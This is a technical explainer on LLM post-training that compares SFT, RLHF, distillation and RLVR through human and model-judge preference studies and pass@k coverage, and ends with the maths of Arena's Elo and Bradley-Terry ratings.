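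The test prompts may also have suited LIMA. One group from the research team wrote 230 of the 300, and another had written some of the training prompts. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that contact between the two groups led to some shared assumptions. They saw the results as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model learns almost all it knows in pretraining, but a preference test can't establish whether that is true.

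GPT-4's judgments largely followed the same pattern as the crowdworkers'. It preferred LIMA's answer to its own 19% of the time. On a shared set of 50 comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with crowdworkers 78% of the time, and crowdworkers agreed with each other 82% of the time. Both figures give half credit when only one of the two judges called a tie.

### From SFT to RLHF in Llama 2

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta applied both SFT and RLHF to the same base model. The developers stopped at 27,540 SFT examples because the SFT model's answers were often as good as those their annotators wrote. They put the remaining effort into preference data, collecting more than 1.4 million comparisons, and trained five successive RLHF versions.

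The chart that tracks Llama 2-Chat's progress from one version to the next relies on model judges, so it doesn't show whether people prefer RLHF to SFT. Meta's reward models rated Llama 2-Chat above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after the third RLHF version. The developers warn that these reward models may favour Llama because they also supplied its training signal. GPT-4 gave Llama a smaller lead, though the latest version still won more than 60% of the time.

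Human raters compared the finished products. On about 4,000 prompts, with three raters judging each comparison, the largest Llama 2-Chat model, with 70 billion parameters, won 36% against ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. Excluding ties, its win rate was about 53%. GPT-4 had judged different prompts, so the gap between 53% and its figure of more than 60% isn't a clean measure of how much the judges disagreed. Still, the gap is a good reason not to treat a model judge's win rate as a measure of human preference.

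The human evaluation contained no programming or reasoning prompts, so it couldn't show whether Llama was as capable as ChatGPT in those areas. The third RLHF version trained only on the best answers from the second, and the developers noticed when reading its outputs that it had become worse at writing rhyming poems. They fixed this by adding top-scoring answers from all the earlier versions to the training data.

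### Imitating a stronger model

A few months after ChatGPT's release, developers were training many open models on its answers, and some claimed that their models were nearly as good. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online and a public dataset of ChatGPT's answers.

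About 70 crowdworkers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The quality surprised the researchers at first.

They then ran tests with known answers. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and HumanEval, the programming test, broad imitation brought no improvement over the base model. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, scores fell:

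| Model | Base | After broad imitation | After targeted imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. "Targeted imitation" means training the models instead on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT wrote in the style of the test.

Format may explain some of the drop after broad imitation. Natural Questions requires an exact match, so a model trained on conversations may be marked wrong for giving the correct name in a full sentence. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a conflict between the conversational training data and the tests. Format is a less convincing explanation for the lack of any gain on MMLU, where the model only has to pick an option.

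The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitation model also used one 81% of the time, compared with 13% for the base LLaMA model and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. GPT-4 judged 57% of the base model's answers to have an authoritative tone, and 98% of the imitation model's. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation model both explain how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, with an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. ChatGPT's explanation is mostly right, but the imitation model's is completely wrong.

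This is unsurprising given how SFT works. Nearly every ChatGPT answer has the same confident tone and tidy structure, so nearly every training example reinforces them. Any particular fact appears in few examples or none, and the imitation data were roughly a thousand times smaller than the pretraining data. The crowdworkers saw the style at once, but finding the errors would have taken expertise or a lot of time. The researchers had also removed programming prompts because crowdworkers couldn't judge them reliably, so the comparison left out one of the areas where ChatGPT's lead should have been clearest.

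People could still tell that a better base model produced better answers, but they badly underestimated how far all of these models were behind ChatGPT. Their ratings soon stopped improving with more imitation data, but did improve with a larger base model. GPT-4's ratings showed the same two trends when it acted as judge.

### Now that distillation is routine

Training on a stronger model's output, usually called distillation, is now an ordinary part of post-training. This mostly changes the conditions of the 2023 experiment rather than contradicting it. In that experiment, targeted data had already closed nearly two thirds of the 13-billion-parameter model's gap to ChatGPT on Natural Questions. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that matching ChatGPT on all kinds of tasks would need far more data, of greater variety and quality, or a better base model.

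Developers have since obtained both. Tülu 3's SFT stage used about ten times as many prompts as there were examples in the 2023 imitation set. Olmo 3's Think model learned from two teacher models and made large gains in school mathematics, although DPO and RLVR also contributed to those gains. On-policy distillation adds feedback on the student model's own mistakes.

It is therefore no longer safe to assume that a distilled model has learned only its teacher's style, but the warning about human judges still holds. A model needs far less data to learn a confident, well-organised manner than to become reliable, and people comparing two answers on an unfamiliar subject still have trouble telling whether an answer is reliable or only sounds it.

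### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons with human judges tend to be small and specialised. *Enhancing Paraphrase Type Generation* (2025) had people rank 260 sets of paraphrases. The judges were told to put last any paraphrase that made the wrong kind of change. They ranked a DPO model's paraphrase first more often than an SFT model's (33% of sets) or an untuned baseline's (6%). This is the same order as in the InstructGPT study, on a task where judges were partly assessing whether the model did what the prompt asked.

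*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a 7-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek R1, before and after reinforcement learning. To produce the reward, a language model scored each answer for overall quality and against criteria written for that prompt, and programs checked any requirements they could, such as a word limit. No model of human preferences was involved. Three people and four language models compared the two versions' answers to 150 prompts, two thirds of them from writing benchmarks. The table gives the majority verdict of each group.

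| Judges | New model preferred | Tie | Old model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 50.7% | 40.7% | 8.7% |
| Four language models | 63.3% | 23.3% | 13.3% |

The model judges gave the new model a higher win rate than people did because they called fewer ties. Among the pairs with a winner, people chose the new model 85% of the time and the model judges chose it 83% of the time. These rates are close, but the three people were volunteers from inside the organisation with no special expertise, and the researchers present the exercise only as a rough check.

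The same work also reports scores for Rubicon-Preview, which another team trained from Qwen3-30B-A3B by reinforcement learning. Rubicon-Preview scored 8.6 points higher than the original model on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge, but 2.7 points lower on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a model has followed explicit instructions. The researchers' own reinforcement learning, also starting from Qwen3-30B-A3B, raised both scores, so a trade-off between them isn't inevitable.

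Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, used expert judges and a tighter design. They wanted a model whose answers fit a framework based on Islamic ethics, theology and law. They trained three models from the same base, a version of Google's Gemma 3 4B with extra Arabic and English pretraining. The first used an existing SFT and DPO recipe. The second had about 2,800 expert-curated examples added to its SFT data. The third had those examples too, plus about 5,400 expert preference pairs added to its DPO data. All three went through both stages, so the comparison tests the added data, not SFT against DPO.

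Three senior scholars judged answers to 150 new prompts without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the model with the added SFT examples in 51.3% of judgements and the original in 14.4%; the rest were ties or cases where both answers failed. The new examples made up only about a thousandth of the SFT data. Adding the preference pairs brought a much smaller gain. The scholars preferred the model with the pairs in 28.0% of judgements and the model with only the added SFT examples in 20.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

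The scholars had led the teams that wrote the training data, and each had written a third of the test prompts. They were therefore well placed to recognise what the project was aiming for, but they were not neutral. They also often disagreed about individual answers. Their agreement was 0.18 for the first comparison and 0.04 for the second, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even so, each of the three preferred both of the models with added data to the original. Standard tests in Arabic and English showed no broad decline in general ability, so the scholars' strong preference came from a change that those tests were not designed to measure.

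## Does post-training add capability or make it easier to use?

Post-training can greatly raise the share of problems that a model solves on its first attempt. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets the model solve problems that were beyond its base model. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "capability", which can refer to:

- accuracy, or how often a single attempt succeeds
- coverage, or which problems the model solves at least once in many attempts
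- potential, or what the model could do after further training

Training can raise one of accuracy, coverage and potential while lowering another, and they matter to different people. A leaderboard voter sees one answer from each model, so votes can reflect accuracy but not coverage. Coverage matters to someone with a program that can pick out the correct answer. Potential matters most to a developer choosing a model to build on.

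### The case that the base model already has the ability

Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis along with LIMA. They suggested that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that post-training teaches it which of its many learned formats to use with users.

If that is right, a few examples should be enough. The main evidence was how well crowdworkers rated LIMA, but a smaller result is more convincing. LIMA's 1,000 training examples included no dialogues, yet the model could hold a coherent conversation over several turns, and adding just 30 sample dialogues made it much better at this. Thirty examples seem far too few to teach a model how conversation works, so it had probably learned that from its pretraining text.

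In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared chat models with their base models token by token to see what post-training had changed. They had a chat model answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's choice. Llama 2 7B and its chat version agreed on the most likely token at 77.7% of positions, and the chat model's choice was among the base model's top three at 92.2%. Two other pairs of models gave similar results.

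Most of the tokens that changed after post-training concerned style or safety, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and "sorry". In an answer about dogs, the key word "Chihuahua" was also the base model's first choice. The base and post-trained models differed less as an answer went on.

This comparison favors the base model because it always continues from text that the chat model wrote. An opening such as "Thank you for asking! The" already makes the base model much more likely to continue as an assistant would. A small share of tokens can also matter a great deal, since one wrong step in a calculation can make everything after it wrong.

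Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour without any training. Their method, URIAL, puts the same 1,011 tokens before every request. These tokens contain general instructions for an assistant, followed by three sample questions with carefully styled answers. GPT-4 scored the results from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored them on safety. The table gives the average of the six scores.

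| Base model | Base with a simple template | Base with URIAL | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | not tested | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |

With the two stronger base models, prompting with three examples scored slightly higher than the developers' own post-training, but the scores came from judge models and were mostly for conversational answers. The open models remained weak at programming and mathematics with or without URIAL, and Lin and colleagues say that training may still be necessary for such tasks. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) fairly objects that experiments like these show only that superficial methods work to some degree.

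GPT-4's exam averages are better evidence because exams have known answers, and post-training barely changed those averages. But that result covers only one model's post-training in 2023, and other post-training might have raised the scores.

### The case that post-training adds ability

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that its supporters had mostly tested chat, where a change of style goes a long way. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on one task at a time and varied the number of examples. The tasks were school mathematics, questions that need several steps, programming and following instructions. Performance $P$ grew with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

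$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $b$ is a constant for each model and task. Each tenfold increase in examples therefore multiplies performance by the same factor, and the first thousand examples have no special importance.

Another experiment compared two versions of Llama 3 8B, one trained on 1,000 examples from LIMA and the other on 1,000 examples of the task itself. GPT-4o judged which version's answers were better.

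| Measure | LIMA examples | Task examples |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics: accuracy | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| School mathematics: judge's preference | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step questions: accuracy | 21% | 36% |
| Multi-step questions: judge's preference | 20% | 57% |

In mathematics, the judge almost always preferred the LIMA version, even though it was right less than a third as often as the other version. Win rates can therefore be very misleading. Raghavendra and colleagues think the judge favored the chatbot style of the LIMA version's answers.

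They then sorted the models' mistakes by type. A hundred examples fixed most formatting errors, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts. But reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the number of examples grew, so the continued improvement wasn't only in style.

The improvement could still come from using existing ability more reliably, and another of the researchers' experiments shows how. They wrote questions about 100 news events from after the base model's knowledge cutoff and fine-tuned a version of the model on multi-step questions that contained no information from after that date. The base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly, and the fine-tuned version answered 32%. Since the fine-tuning hadn't supplied the facts, the extra correct answers must have come from better use of what the model had already learned, or from better guesses.

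*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to vague terms. Supporters of the hypothesis cite how few examples are needed, how few parameters change, or the success of prompting alone, which are different claims. Critics can also exploit the lack of precise definitions of "knowledge" and "capabilities" before this paper.

### Which scores move at which stage

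Published results for each training stage help separate adding capability from making it easier to use. The table lists Lambert and colleagues' scores for the smallest and largest Tülu 3 models after SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order. PopQA tests factual recall.

| Test | 8B | 405B |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 29.3 → 29.3 → 29.1 | 55.7 → 55.4 → 55.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 → 84.3 → 87.6 | 93.6 → 94.2 → 95.5 |
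| MATH (competition mathematics) | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 | 63.4 → 59.9 → 67.3 |
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 72.8 → 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.4 → 85.0 → 86.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate, model judge) | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 | 30.4 → 49.8 → 51.4 |
| Safety average | 93.1 → 87.2 → 85.5 | 87.7 → 85.5 → 86.7 |

Factual recall hardly changed after SFT, as the hypothesis predicts. DPO produced nearly all the increase in win rate. The 8B model also improved at mathematics after DPO, but the 405B model's MATH score fell by 3.5 points while its win rate rose by 19.4. RLVR then raised the 405B model's MATH score by 7.4 points and had little effect on its win rate. This makes sense because RLVR directly rewarded correct mathematics.

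The table has no scores for the base models, so it can't show what SFT did. *Olmo 3* (2025) released checkpoints from every stage, including the base model, so other researchers can make that comparison. Karouzos and colleagues' results for school mathematics, described earlier, show a large gain in accuracy from the base model to the final Think model, but they don't show whether the final model can solve any problems that the base model never could.

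### Measuring coverage with pass@k

One way to test whether post-training adds capability is to sample many answers to each problem from the base model. The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over a test's problems.

The obvious way to estimate pass@100 is to sample 100 answers and see whether any is correct, but the result then depends heavily on luck. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a steadier estimator that earlier researchers had developed for programming tests. They sampled $n$ answers to each problem, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and counted the correct ones, $c$. The estimate for that problem is

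$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of sets of $k$ answers, drawn from the $n$, that contain no correct answer. This estimator is unbiased, meaning it gives the true value on average over repeated experiments. The simpler formula $1-(1-c/n)^k$, which uses the observed success rate $c/n$, gives values that are too low on average when $k$ is above 1.

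For example, suppose a test has two problems and each model answers each problem 200 times.

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to problem A | 60 | 180 |
| Correct answers to problem B | 4 | 0 |
| pass@1 | 16% | 45% |
| pass@10 | 58% | 50% |
| pass@100 | 97% | 50% |

At $k=1$ the estimate is $c/n$, so the base model scores 16%, the average of 30% and 2%. At $k=100$ it is almost certain to solve problem A, and its estimate for problem B is $1-\binom{196}{100}/\binom{200}{100}$, or 94%. More attempts don't help the tuned model on problem B, because none of its 200 answers was correct. The tuned model is nearly three times as accurate as the base model on a single attempt, but it covers half as many problems.

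### Base models catch up with more attempts

Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared RLVR models with their base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They ran similar tests on programming and on problems with images, using starting models that had already been instruction-tuned. The RLVR models did better with a single attempt at each problem, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts.

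The table follows one training run on Qwen2.5 7B. Omni-MATH contains olympiad-level problems, and MATH500 is a selection of easier competition problems.

| | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| After 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

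As training continued, accuracy rose and coverage fell, but not in every case. Coverage on MATH500 was slightly above the base model's after 150 steps. Yue and colleagues also compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, and three of them produced models with slightly better coverage than the base model on both tests.

Yue and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that RLVR models use only solutions their base models could already produce. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. The RLVR model solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RLVR model solved 20, including one the starting model had not solved. The RLVR model's solutions were also highly probable under the base model, but this was tested on only two problems.

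With so many attempts, some correct answers will be lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right answer to any given problem. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that looked easy to guess and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest ones left. The base model had at least one sound solution to five of the six problems they could judge clearly, and the RLVR model to four of six. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, since a program could hardly pass a whole set of tests by luck.

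Coverage might not grow because of how GRPO, the usual training method, works. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and each answer scores 1 if correct and 0 if not. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score, divides by the standard deviation, and makes answers with positive results more likely. If every answer in the group is wrong, there is nothing to reinforce. With groups of eight, a model that has a 1% chance of solving a problem will get every answer wrong 92% of the time, so it will rarely learn anything from that problem. Reinforcing common solutions can also make rare ones less likely. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies the lack of signal from unsolved problems as the main obstacle to expanding coverage and proposes a curriculum to overcome it.

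### Sharpening a model without training it

If RLVR mainly makes likely solutions more likely, sampling from the base model in a suitable way should have much the same effect. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) raised the probability of each complete answer to the power 4 and rescaled, as the earlier example did with single jokes. They call the result a power distribution.

Lowering the temperature is different because it raises each token's probability to a power separately. Suppose first step A leads to one solution with 40% probability, while first step B leads to two solutions with 30% probability each. With an exponent of 4, low-temperature sampling gives A a weight of $0.4^4$ and B a weight of $0.6^4$, so A comes up 16% of the time. The power distribution gives A the same weight but B a weight of $0.3^4 + 0.3^4$, so A comes up 61% of the time. The power distribution therefore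 favours a first step that leads to one strong solution over a step that leads to several weaker ones.

Nobody can calculate the rescaling over every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate it. Their program takes a draft, picks a random point and has the base model rewrite everything after it. It then keeps or rejects the rewrite according to the base model's probabilities for the old and new drafts. Repeating this takes about nine times as many tokens as an ordinary answer. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The RLVR model was trained only on mathematics.

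| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base, power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| RLVR | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling nearly matched RLVR in mathematics and science and beat it at programming. It also kept the base model's coverage on MATH500. But lowering the temperature alone closed two thirds of the gap between the base model and RLVR on MATH500, so a good part of RLVR's apparent gain came from testing the base model at an unsuitable temperature. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a way to sample from the same distribution 7 to 40 times faster with comparable accuracy.

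*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that power sampling helped much less on harder problems. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3 4B's base model scored 10.0% with standard sampling and 9.6% with power sampling, compared with 23.1% after RLVR. On MATH500, power sampling closed only 18–27% of the gap for three pairs of models. The standard sampling in these tests already used a fairly low temperature, which probably explains part of the difference from Karan and Du's results.

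Zhang and colleagues then ran the base and RLVR models side by side. When the two models' most likely next tokens differed, the researchers used the RLVR model's choice. The base model generated the rest, so only about 4% of the tokens came from the RLVR model. On 120 AIME problems, this hybrid was right 18.4% of the time, versus 10.0% for the base model and 19.3% for the RLVR model.

Some of this gain came from the word "Alright", which the hybrid always wrote first. Forcing the base model to begin the same way raised its score to 13.2%. The RLVR model also often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed points lowered its score to 4.5%. In the successful answers that Zhang and colleagues examined, about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording.

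Here, changing 4% of tokens nearly doubled accuracy on hard problems. This weakens the argument of Lin and colleagues, who took the small share of tokens changed by post-training as a sign that it is superficial.

They also complicate the argument from coverage. With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the RLVR model 61.4%, so the RLVR model no longer had a lead. The hybrid solved 67.5%. Its lead was statistically significant over the RLVR model but not quite over the base model. RLVR had evidently taught the model some choices that were more useful than the RLVR model's own coverage suggests. However, the hybrid is a research tool, since it has to run both models for every token.

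### Problems gained and lost

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training could enable a model to solve problems its base model can't. Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve. By 2026, several researchers were tracking which problems a model gained and lost the ability to solve, instead of looking only at the total number solved.

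*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) started with problems that the base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable during RLVR, but a growing number of other problems stopped being solvable. The paper concludes that a falling pass@256 is a sign of overtraining and doesn't prove that the model has learned nothing new.

Some of those gains could be due to chance. If a base model solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average, it will fail 256 times in a row 60% of the time. A second batch of 256 attempts would then include a success 40% of the time without any training. Another experiment in the same work is more convincing because its test problems weren't selected for the model's past failures. Training only on problems where the model had failed all eight attempts raised overall pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests.

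In ordinary GRPO training, gains and losses can nearly cancel out. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve and newly solved 5.4%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that preserving rare solutions, making common ones reliable and discovering new ones should be separate training goals, because a simple reward for correct answers does not distinguish between them. Most of its method's advantage came from not losing problems that the base model could occasionally solve. That evidence covers one family of models and two mathematics tests.

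Evidence from inside the models also supports the view that RLVR mostly sharpens existing abilities. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines how models internally represent arithmetic errors. It concludes that RLVR improves results by changing the final output probabilities and leaves those representations largely unchanged.

In these experiments, RLVR mostly made models reliable at things their base models could do occasionally, and it added a smaller number of new solutions. But the experiments used fairly small open models and short training runs, so they don't set a limit on what leading developers can achieve with far more computing and longer training.

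### The alignment tax

Post-training can also make a model worse at some tasks while improving its behaviour. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax. In an early example, InstructGPT's reading and translation scores dropped after RLHF.

SFT can also lower benchmark scores. Lin and colleagues cite tests from 2023 in which SFT on one dataset lowered Llama 13B's MMLU score from 42.5 to 30.3 and halved its programming score. SFT on a second dataset lowered its score on a set of reasoning tasks from 36.9 to 2.8. Many of those tasks offer only a few possible answers, so 2.8 is worse than guessing. The model had probably stopped answering in the expected format, which is easier to fix than a loss of reasoning ability.

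Lin and colleagues also saw signs of forgotten knowledge. Prompted with URIAL, the Mistral 7B base model correctly answered that Facebook's parent company had changed its name, while the SFT version answered that it hadn't.

OpenAI reduced the alignment tax by mixing in pretraining text, while Lambert and colleagues chose their training data carefully. For mathematics, they first trained specialised models to see how high the scores could go, then adjusted the general data mixture to bring the main model closer to that level. Some scores still fell, including safety after DPO. Later stages can also repair earlier damage, as RLVR did for the 405B model's competition mathematics.

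A model that loses coverage, variety or calibration during post-training may still score as well as before, or better, on benchmarks that allow one attempt per question.

### What further training can reach

Distillation is the clearest case of post-training adding capability. Yue and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a much stronger model. Its pass@k stayed well above the base model's however many attempts they allowed, whereas the RLVR version's advantage disappeared as attempts increased. The distilled model was trained by SFT, as LIMA was, so SFT can add capability if the examples contain reasoning that the base model lacks.

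The quality of the base model still matters. In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments, models that started out better at a task remained better however many examples they received, and larger models gained more from additional data. But a model that is already a good assistant can be a poor starting point for further training. When the researchers taught models new facts, they left out Meta's Instruct version of Llama 3 8B because it did badly, which they attributed to its strong training to refuse requests.

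## How do pairwise votes become an Elo-style rating?

Arena gives each model a number, chosen so that the gap between two models' numbers predicts how often people will prefer one to the other. It began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became a company called LMArena, which then shortened its name to Arena. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, reported 4,700 votes on nine open models after the site's first week, in spring 2023. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in a paper also called *Chatbot Arena*, counted about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people on more than 50 models by January 2024. On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) showed 9,241,799 votes and 427 models. Since August 2025, the vote total has included battles against models that are no longer on the leaderboard.

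### From prompt to vote

A visitor types a request, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The visitor can vote for either answer, call a tie, say both are bad, or keep chatting until one model does better. Arena's *FAQ* says that the models' names appear only after the vote, and that votes cast once the names are visible don't count. In Chiang and colleagues' data, the average conversation had 1.3 turns, so most people voted after a single exchange.

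Since a redesign in May 2025, voters have been able to continue the conversation after voting. The site picks two new models and gives both the winning answer as context. After a tie, each new model continues from the answer on its own side. LMArena (2025) reported that about 70% of votes came from the first round of a conversation, though one conversation reached 118 votes.

Votes now also come from ordinary one-model chats. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), 10% of these chats on the site have turned into battles between two randomly chosen models since March 2026, and Arena began counting the resulting votes on 12 May. The requests in these battles tend to be longer and harder and to involve more programming, and the models receive the earlier conversation as context.

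Arena also discards some votes before calculating the ratings. It limits how often a popular prompt can count, which removes about 10% of votes. It also drops votes from conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering (under 4% of votes) and votes from people whose choices look arbitrary.

### Online Elo and the order of votes

The first leaderboard used the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, A's expected score against B is

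$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

After each vote, A's rating changes to

$$R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

where $S_A$ is 1 if A won, 0 if it lost and ½ for a tie. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The constant $K$ limits how far one vote can move a rating. A win that the ratings already predicted moves them only a little, while an upset moves them a lot.

Elo is an online method that processes votes one at a time, and their order affects the result. Suppose two models start at 1,000, $K$ is 32, and each model wins two of four votes. The table compares two orders of these votes.

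| | A wins twice, then B: A's rating | B's rating | B wins twice, then A: A's rating | B's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Vote 1 | 1,016 | 984 | 984 | 1,016 |
| Vote 2 | 1,030.5 | 969.5 | 969.5 | 1,030.5 |
| Vote 3 | 1,011.7 | 988.3 | 988.3 | 1,011.7 |
| Vote 4 | 994.7 | 1,005.3 | 1,005.3 | 994.7 |

The models have identical records, but the one that won most recently finishes about 11 points ahead. Giving recent games more weight makes sense for chess players, whose skill changes over time, but much less sense for a language model whose parameters stay the same. Reducing $K$ to 4 would cut the final gap to 0.2 points, but a new model would then gain only 2 points for beating an equally rated opponent and would take a long time to reach its proper level.

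At first, the site's developers dealt with this by shuffling the votes into 1,000 different orders and combining the resulting ratings. That made the ratings stable, but the problem was avoidable. In its December 2023 *Chatbot Arena* update, LMSYS, the research group then running the site, gave two reasons for changing the method. It had the complete history of votes, so it didn't need to process them one at a time, and most of the models didn't change.

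### Fitting all the votes at once

The replacement was the Bradley–Terry model, the same one that turns human comparisons into a reward model in RLHF. It uses Elo's formula for the expected score but treats each model's strength as fixed. Let $w_{ij}$ be the number of times model $i$ beat model $j$, and let

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}$$

be the predicted chance that it does so. The best ratings are those that make the actual votes most probable, which means maximising the log-likelihood

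$$\log L(R) = \sum_{i<j}\big[w_{ij}\log p_{ij} + w_{ji}\log(1-p_{ij})\big]$$

This formula uses only the totals, so the order of the votes can't affect the ratings. In the four-vote example, both models get the same rating.

A slightly larger example has three models, with 100 battles between each pair. A beats B 60 times, B beats C 60 times, and A beats C 75 times. In total, A has 135 wins, B has 100 and C has 65.

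One way to find the ratings is to give each model a positive strength $\pi_i$, where a strength ten times as large means a rating 400 points higher. All the strengths start at 1, and each step replaces them with

$$\pi_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{W_i}{\sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij}/(\pi_i+\pi_j)}$$

where $W_i$ is the model's total wins and $n_{ij}$ is the number of battles between $i$ and $j$. In the first step, A's new strength is 135 divided by (100/2 + 100/2), or 1.35. The table converts the strengths to ratings after each step, holding B at 1,000.

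| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Step 1 | 1,052 | 1,000 | 925 |
| Step 2 | 1,071 | 1,000 | 913 |
| Step 3 | 1,079 | 1,000 | 913 |
| Final | 1,086 | 1,000 | 914 |

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses this kind of algorithm to rate models from about 1.8 million battles.

The final ratings predict that A beats B 62.1% of the time, B beats C 62.1% and A beats C 72.9%. None of these matches the actual win rate exactly, because three numbers on one scale can't reproduce these three results. But each model's predicted total wins do match its actual total. A's predicted wins, 62.1 against B and 72.9 against C, add up to the 135 it actually had.

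If A and C had never met, their results against B would still have put A 141 points above C, a predicted win rate of 69%. This is how Arena can compare hundreds of models without pairing every model with every other. The method assumes that one number per model is enough to predict win rates. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tests this assumption on Arena votes and finds that it fails in some comparisons.

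The other assumption, that models stay the same, immediately affected the leaderboard. OpenAI had updated GPT-4 in June 2023, and the site had been combining votes for the old and new versions. When LMSYS separated them, the March version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152. That gap predicts that people would choose the older model 57% of the time. But the two versions had mostly faced different users and opponents, so LMSYS brought the older one back to collect new votes, and it still did well in the first 1,000.

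### How ties count

Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, so the formula predicts an expected score, which is the share of wins plus half the share of ties. A model that wins 60 of 100 battles and loses 40 has an expected score of 60%, as does a model that wins 20 and ties 80. Both would be rated 70 points above their opponent, though the second would almost never lose to it.

A tie on an easy question is weak evidence that two models are equally good, since nearly any model might have answered it well. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* treats "both are bad" votes as ties, although two bad answers are a different result from two good ones. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that leaving ratings unchanged after ties improved predictions of later votes by an average of 1.1% with an online version of Bradley–Terry.

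Calculating ratings from only the decisive votes, rather than all votes, seems to matter little for the overall order. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* found a correlation of 0.999 between the two sets of ratings.

### When some pairs meet more often

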